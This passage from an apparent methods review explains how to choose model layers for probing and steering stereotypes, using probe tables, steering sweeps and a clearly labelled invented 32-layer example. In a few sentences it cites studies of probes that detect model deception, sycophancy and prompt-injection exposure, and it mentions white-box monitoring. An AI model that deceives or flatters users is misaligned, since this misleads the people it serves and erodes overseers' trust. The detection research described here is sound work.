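| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.29 | High | 92.5% | 0.621 |
| | 13 | 0.46 | Random choice | 92.5% | 0.621 |
| | 16 | 0.57 | High | 90.0% | 0.591 |
| | 20 | 0.71 | Low | 100% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 0.16 | Low | 62.5% | 0.486 |
| | 13 | 0.20 | Random choice | 57.5% | 0.373 |
| | 25 | 0.39 | High | 90.0% | 0.741 |
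| | 36 | 0.56 | High | 97.5% | 0.733 |

Of the four layers, the low-attention layer gives the best results in the smaller model, where it is the deepest, but does poorly in the larger model, where it is the shallowest. These results come from about 40 test questions per model, so small differences mean little.

The accuracy scores also make the probes look better than they are. The smaller model chose "unknown" for 80% of these questions and the larger one for 75%, so a probe that always predicted "unknown" would be right that often. At layers 10 and 13 of the larger model, the probes scored below 75%. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that data leakage could also have raised the scores.

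The paper says the earliest layers it tested score low because they "have not yet developed complex semantic abstractions", but its setup allows a simpler explanation. The probe reads the token that contains the number of the chosen answer, and the options appear in random order, so attention first has to bring information from that option's text to the number token. In the early layers, the model could already represent the stereotype at the words themselves.

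Chain-of-thought often made attention to the two words more balanced, but probes could still predict the chosen option. This is weak evidence that the bias remained, because a probe could detect which type of answer the model had just given without detecting any preference that caused it.

### Reading, forming and using a stereotype

The different depths reported in these studies can all be correct because they describe different tokens and different steps. In a question about "black" and "revolver", a model might determine the meaning of "black" in early layers, relate it to "revolver" in middle layers, and produce an answer at the final token in late layers. Inserting activations at "black" would then work best in early layers, a probe on the whole text would do best in middle layers, and patching the final token would have the largest effect in late layers.

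No experiment has followed one stereotype through all these steps. Sun and colleagues changed the meaning of a word, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues used probes to distinguish answers that fit the text from answers that contradicted it. Neither design identifies the layer where a model first links a group to a trait.

A model can also start using information that contributes to a biased answer before the layers where probes do well. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by changing layers 5 to 14 of a 32-layer Llama model. In a closely related model of the same size, the probes of Tumurchuluun and colleagues didn't beat chance until about layer 8. A layer with a low probe score can therefore still hold something that affects a biased answer, such as the meaning of a single word that the model hasn't yet related to the rest of the question.

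## How to choose layers for a study of stereotypes

A researcher may want to detect a stereotype, explain how a model arrives at it, or change the model's answers. These purposes can require different layers even in the same model, so the researcher has to define the purpose before choosing layers. "Detect whether an answer fits a stereotype about age" and "reduce the share of such answers" are specific enough to guide the choice, but "study age bias" is too vague.

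### A procedure

1. Write down the purpose and the target, which may be a group attribute, an impression of the writer, or the combination of a group and a trait.
2. Write test items in which single words don't reveal the label, as with the librarian and the wrestler. Include layer 0 as a baseline anyway, because such items often contain clues that nobody planned.
3. Probe every layer and compare the layers on validation data only. If the study compares models, probe the same number of layers in each. In preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues took the best of every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances of a high score, so they switched to 12 layers per model.
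4. Keep a band of neighbouring layers that clearly beat the baselines and score about as well as the best layer.
5. Test the band on new wording, on groups missing from the training data and in other languages.
6. Before claiming that these layers matter for the answer, change the activations there and at layers outside the band. Compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.
7. Report the scores at all layers, with baselines and intervals, including the layers where the intervention failed.

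A band of layers is a better choice than the single best-scoring layer because the top scores are often almost equal. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the layer used for the main experiments scored within 0.006 AUC of the best layer for all three concepts in all three models. The width of the band has to be based on the data because it can differ between models. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input had broad plateaus in some models and narrow ones in others.

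A layer that scores well in cross-validation can score much lower on new test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes probes for deception trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 12 had an AUC of 1.000 in cross-validation, but on dialogues in which a character had a reason to lie, the best probe at that layer reached only 0.706.

### Steering needs its own sweep

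Steering is an intervention that adds a direction to a layer's activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ is often the difference between the average vectors of two classes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe scores best, but the deception study chose the two separately. For detection it took the earliest layer with the highest AUC. For steering it took the five neighbouring layers where adding the direction most changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript:

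| Behaviour | Detection layer (of 32) | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |
| Awareness that the stakes are high | 20 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, steering worked best about ten layers earlier than detection did. However, these layers were chosen for their effect on the model's judgements, and on new data the same steering often barely changed the text the model wrote. A study that aims to reduce stereotyped answers should therefore choose its layers by their effect on those answers.

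The gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering varies. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. They report that steering in the right layers was 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's peak, but they steered four layers together in the first case and only one in the second. When they steered a single layer, the measured joy in the model's texts rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and by 0.021 at layer 27, but with 30 prompts neither effect was clearly different from zero. Layer 27 was also the last layer in that model, so no attention or MLP remained to act on the change.

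Probe scores can still narrow the search in some cases. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) ranked the layers of speech models by probe accuracy and by the benefit of steering. For sex and gender in one model, the two measures had almost no correlation (0.004), and the best layers were 9 and 23, respectively. For age in another model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 and 12. Researchers can't tell which of these cases a new study resembles without a steering sweep.

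The sweep should also vary the steering strength. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), steering had a strong effect only at layers 11 to 13, and from layer 19 onwards extra strength helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Steering at a single layer may also fail because later layers undo it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the change from steering one layer disappeared within a few layers, but the change from steering a range of layers lasted to the output. A failed attempt at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no influence.

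### What the common shortcuts risk

Some studies leave out the early layers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), a study of political bias, used layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 on the grounds that early layers "capture lexical patterns". They often do, but a researcher needs to measure those patterns before attributing a later layer's score to meaning. Skipping early layers may also discard candidates for an intervention. Of the 400 GPT-2 features that D'Souza ranked as most specific to stereotypical words, 130 were in the first four of twelve layers, about as many as an even spread would put there. This is a reason to include early layers in the search, but it doesn't show that they cause stereotypes, since switching off the top features barely changed the model's preferences.

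Using the midpoint is cheap and avoids picking a layer by its test score. For probing, the 60% rule of Odonnat and colleagues is a default of this kind. For interventions, the best direct test comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its researchers measured how strongly six models prefer continuations in Standard American English, even after text in African American English. They then steered towards the dialect in four ways. To find the layers that matter, they used a form of activation patching that first adds noise to the embeddings of dialect words and then restores the original vectors one layer at a time (causal tracing). The table shows the remaining preference for the standard variety, so lower is better:

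| Model | No steering | Top traced layer | Four random layers | Four middle layers | Four traced layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 60.6 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 48.2 |
| Phi-3 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 68.9 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.9 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 31.2 | 27.6 |

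The middle layers did worse than randomly chosen layers in three of the six models. The traced layers did best in all six, although part of their advantage may come from the method also steering the more important layers more strongly.

The last layer is the easiest to extract, and a property may still be readable there, but it is a poor choice for steering. A large difference between groups in late layers also doesn't mean that those layers affect the model's decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of high-stakes decisions such as approvals, the difference between demographic groups grew from nearly 0 to about 1,200 across the layers, yet steering changed decisions only when applied to the middle layers. Some of that growth may reflect longer vectors.

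Choosing the layer with the peak score at least uses the data, but it can exaggerate both the score and how precisely the location is known. The researcher may also choose the wrong layer if the peak comes from a flaw in the texts. Using a threshold has a similar weakness. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) intervenes at every layer where the steering direction separates the classes with an F1 above 0.7, measured on the same texts that produced the direction. If the contrastive pairs are easy to separate, nearly every layer could pass this threshold.

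Combining all layers avoids having to choose one, and sometimes improves detection. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs an outside tool. In all six models, joining the vectors of all layers gave an AUC 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the middle and last layers alone. The best single layer might have narrowed that gap. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers did about as well as a probe on one layer at 80% of the model's depth, and small nonlinear probes did worse with all layers than with one. Joining the 33 vectors of Llama-3.1-8B gives a probe about 135,000 weights to fit, which makes overfitting more likely on a small set of stereotypes.

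*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) used a classifier that follows how activations change through the layers. Trained on one set of science questions, it averaged 82.7% on three other datasets, compared with 66.0% for a linear probe on a single layer. The classifier is also more complex than a linear probe, so the extra layers may not explain the whole gain. Any probe that combines layers is also less useful for explaining a stereotype, because its score can't be tied to a particular depth.

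### Can a cheap score replace the steering sweep?

Trying every layer at several strengths takes many runs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a shortcut that uses only the activations from which they had built the steering direction. They projected each text's vector onto that direction and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}$$

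where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two classes and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and –1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4.

A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. When three models were tested on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs per behaviour and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and raised this to 97%. When the models wrote free text, trying the top three layers achieved 90% to 100% of the best layer's improvement, depending on which tokens the vectors came from.

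The layer with the highest $d'$ is sometimes a poor choice, which the medians don't show. In Gemma 2 9B, steering towards hallucination raised the share of matching answers from 32% to 72% at that layer, but to 96% at the best layer. The search covered only layers 10 to 31, so we don't know whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, found separability much less reliable. They steered five models towards six personality traits and attitudes, and compared it with random layers and two other rules. LayerNavigator combines separability with how consistently the pairs of texts differ in the same direction. TopoSteer takes the difference vector of each pair and measures the length of the shortest network of lines that connects them all, which favours layers where the pairs differ in varied ways. The table gives the average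 probability of the desired answer after steering one layer:

| Model | No steering | Most separable layer | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

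In three of the five models, steering at the most separable layer did worse than steering at a random layer, and in Qwen 3B it did worse than not steering. Steering at the three most separable layers lowered Qwen 3B's result further, to 56.4%.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer on validation data and had already excluded the first ten layers, while Nguyen and colleagues used one strength throughout. The 83% is also relative to the best layer, so it doesn't show how well a random layer between 10 and 31 would have done. It makes sense to use $d'$ to decide which layers to try first, then test a few random layers as well. If the best layer varies from one prompt to another, no single layer will be best for all of them. *Where to Steer* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to predict the layer for each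 input.

### BACH-V: one peak layer per model

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used the peak-layer approach for ten human values, including equality, courage and curiosity. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated ones, and the model under study explained each sentence in its own words. GPT-4o then rated every word of these explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers trained linear probes on the MLP output to predict these ratings and kept the layer with the highest correlation on held-out texts.

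The chosen layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, but 8 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Picking the middle layer would have given layer 21 in Gemma, and skipping the first quarter of the layers would have excluded layer 8.

The probes were trained on abstract explanations, but they also responded to the right value in differently worded descriptions of concrete events, such as children spending hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. A study of stereotypes could likewise train probes on general statements about groups and test them on stories.

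Following the procedure would have revealed two problems in the study. GPT-4o was told to use the value's name in every relevant sentence, so word counts might predict many of the labels, and an early peak like the one in Gemma could partly reflect this. A layer 0 or word-count baseline would show how much. The study also used the same 80 held-out texts to choose the layer and to test the probes on abstract explanations, which favours the chosen layer. The tests on events don't have this second problem.

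Steering shifted the models' judgements of concrete events and their choices between actions, but not their judgements of abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract texts, so those judgements had little room to change. The concrete tests left more room because the researchers had removed the most clear-cut events. The researchers steered only at or near the layer where the probe peaked, so the results show that steering these layers can influence decisions, but not that they are the best place to intervene.

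### CogBias: 80 layers, then steering

Huang and colleagues probed all 80 layers of a Llama and a Qwen model. In their first attempt, accuracy was near-perfect at layer 0, which revealed that the prompts were faulty. If they had started at layer 20, they could have mistaken the high accuracy for a strong result.

With the corrected prompts, most probes for cognitive biases peaked around layer 40, but steering worked best between layers 0 and 15. For social biases, the best steering layers were 15 in Llama and 10 in Qwen, while the probes had peaked at layers 2 and 79 respectively. The steering search was much coarser than the probing because it covered every tenth layer and then only three layers per model in detail.

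Their random control changes what the steering results mean. At a fixed strength, Huang and colleagues compared the learned directions with 100 random ones of the same length:

| Social biases | Change in bias score, learned direction | Change in bias score, random directions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | –0.118 | –0.100 | 0.37 |
| Qwen | –0.119 | –0.114 | 0.84 |

None of the eight comparisons across models and types of bias showed a significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that social bias is located in the early layers. Almost any push of this size may disrupt the answer when applied there, because its effect passes through many more layers before the output.

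Disruption is a concern in this study because the overall reductions in bias of 26% to 32% needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 in Llama. At a strength of 0.1, Llama kept nearly all its performance on 25 benchmarks, but bias fell by only 5% to 9%. In preliminary tests with ten very easy questions, accuracy dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5. A model this disrupted may give fewer stereotyped answers simply because fewer of its answers are usable.

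### An invented case with 32 layers

Suppose a researcher studies age stereotypes in a 32-layer model (all numbers here are invented). Each of 400 test prompts describes a teenager and a pensioner and asks which one did something. The stereotypical answer is the teenager in half of the prompts and the pensioner in the other half. One set of probes predicts whether a sentence is about a teenager or a pensioner. Another predicts whether an answer attached to a prompt fits the stereotype. The researcher steers the model at one layer at a time by subtracting the direction that separates the two age groups. Without steering, 70% of the model's answers fit the stereotype, where 50% would mean no preference.

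| Layer | Accuracy for age group | Accuracy for stereotype-consistent answer | Stereotyped answers after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 52% |
| 14 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 56% |
| 18 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 65% |
| 22 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 70% |

Random directions of the same length leave the share between 68% and 71% at every layer. The 95% intervals around the steering results extend about five percentage points in each direction, so the data support a band from layer 6 to layer 14 but are not precise enough to single out layer 9.

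Steering can work at layer 6, even though the stereotype-consistent answer isn't readable yet, because it changes the model's representation of the age group before the model relates that group to the question. Sun and colleagues' experiments on the word "black" worked similarly. Steering does little at layer 0, perhaps because later layers recover the age group from what remains of the word's embedding. By layer 18, the model has mostly determined its answer.

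The layers to use depend on the purpose:

| Purpose | Layers | What a study starting at layer 9 would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the age group | 0 | A single word is enough, so the group attribute doesn't "emerge" in the middle layers |
| Detect a stereotype-consistent answer | 18–22 | The chance-level scores that show the probe isn't just counting words |
| Explain how the answer arises | 0–32 | The stretch in which the model represents the group but the stereotype isn't yet readable |
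| Reduce stereotyped answers | 6–14 | Layers 6 to 8, where steering already works |

The most serious mistake would be to steer at layer 18 because the stereotype probe performs best there. The share of stereotyped answers would fall only from 70% to 65%, and the researcher might conclude that the model's representation of age has little to do with its stereotypes. Steering at layer 9 lowers the share to 52%. Before recommending layer 9, the researcher should check questions in which age is relevant, such as which of the two people can draw a state pension, because subtracting the age direction may make those answers worse.
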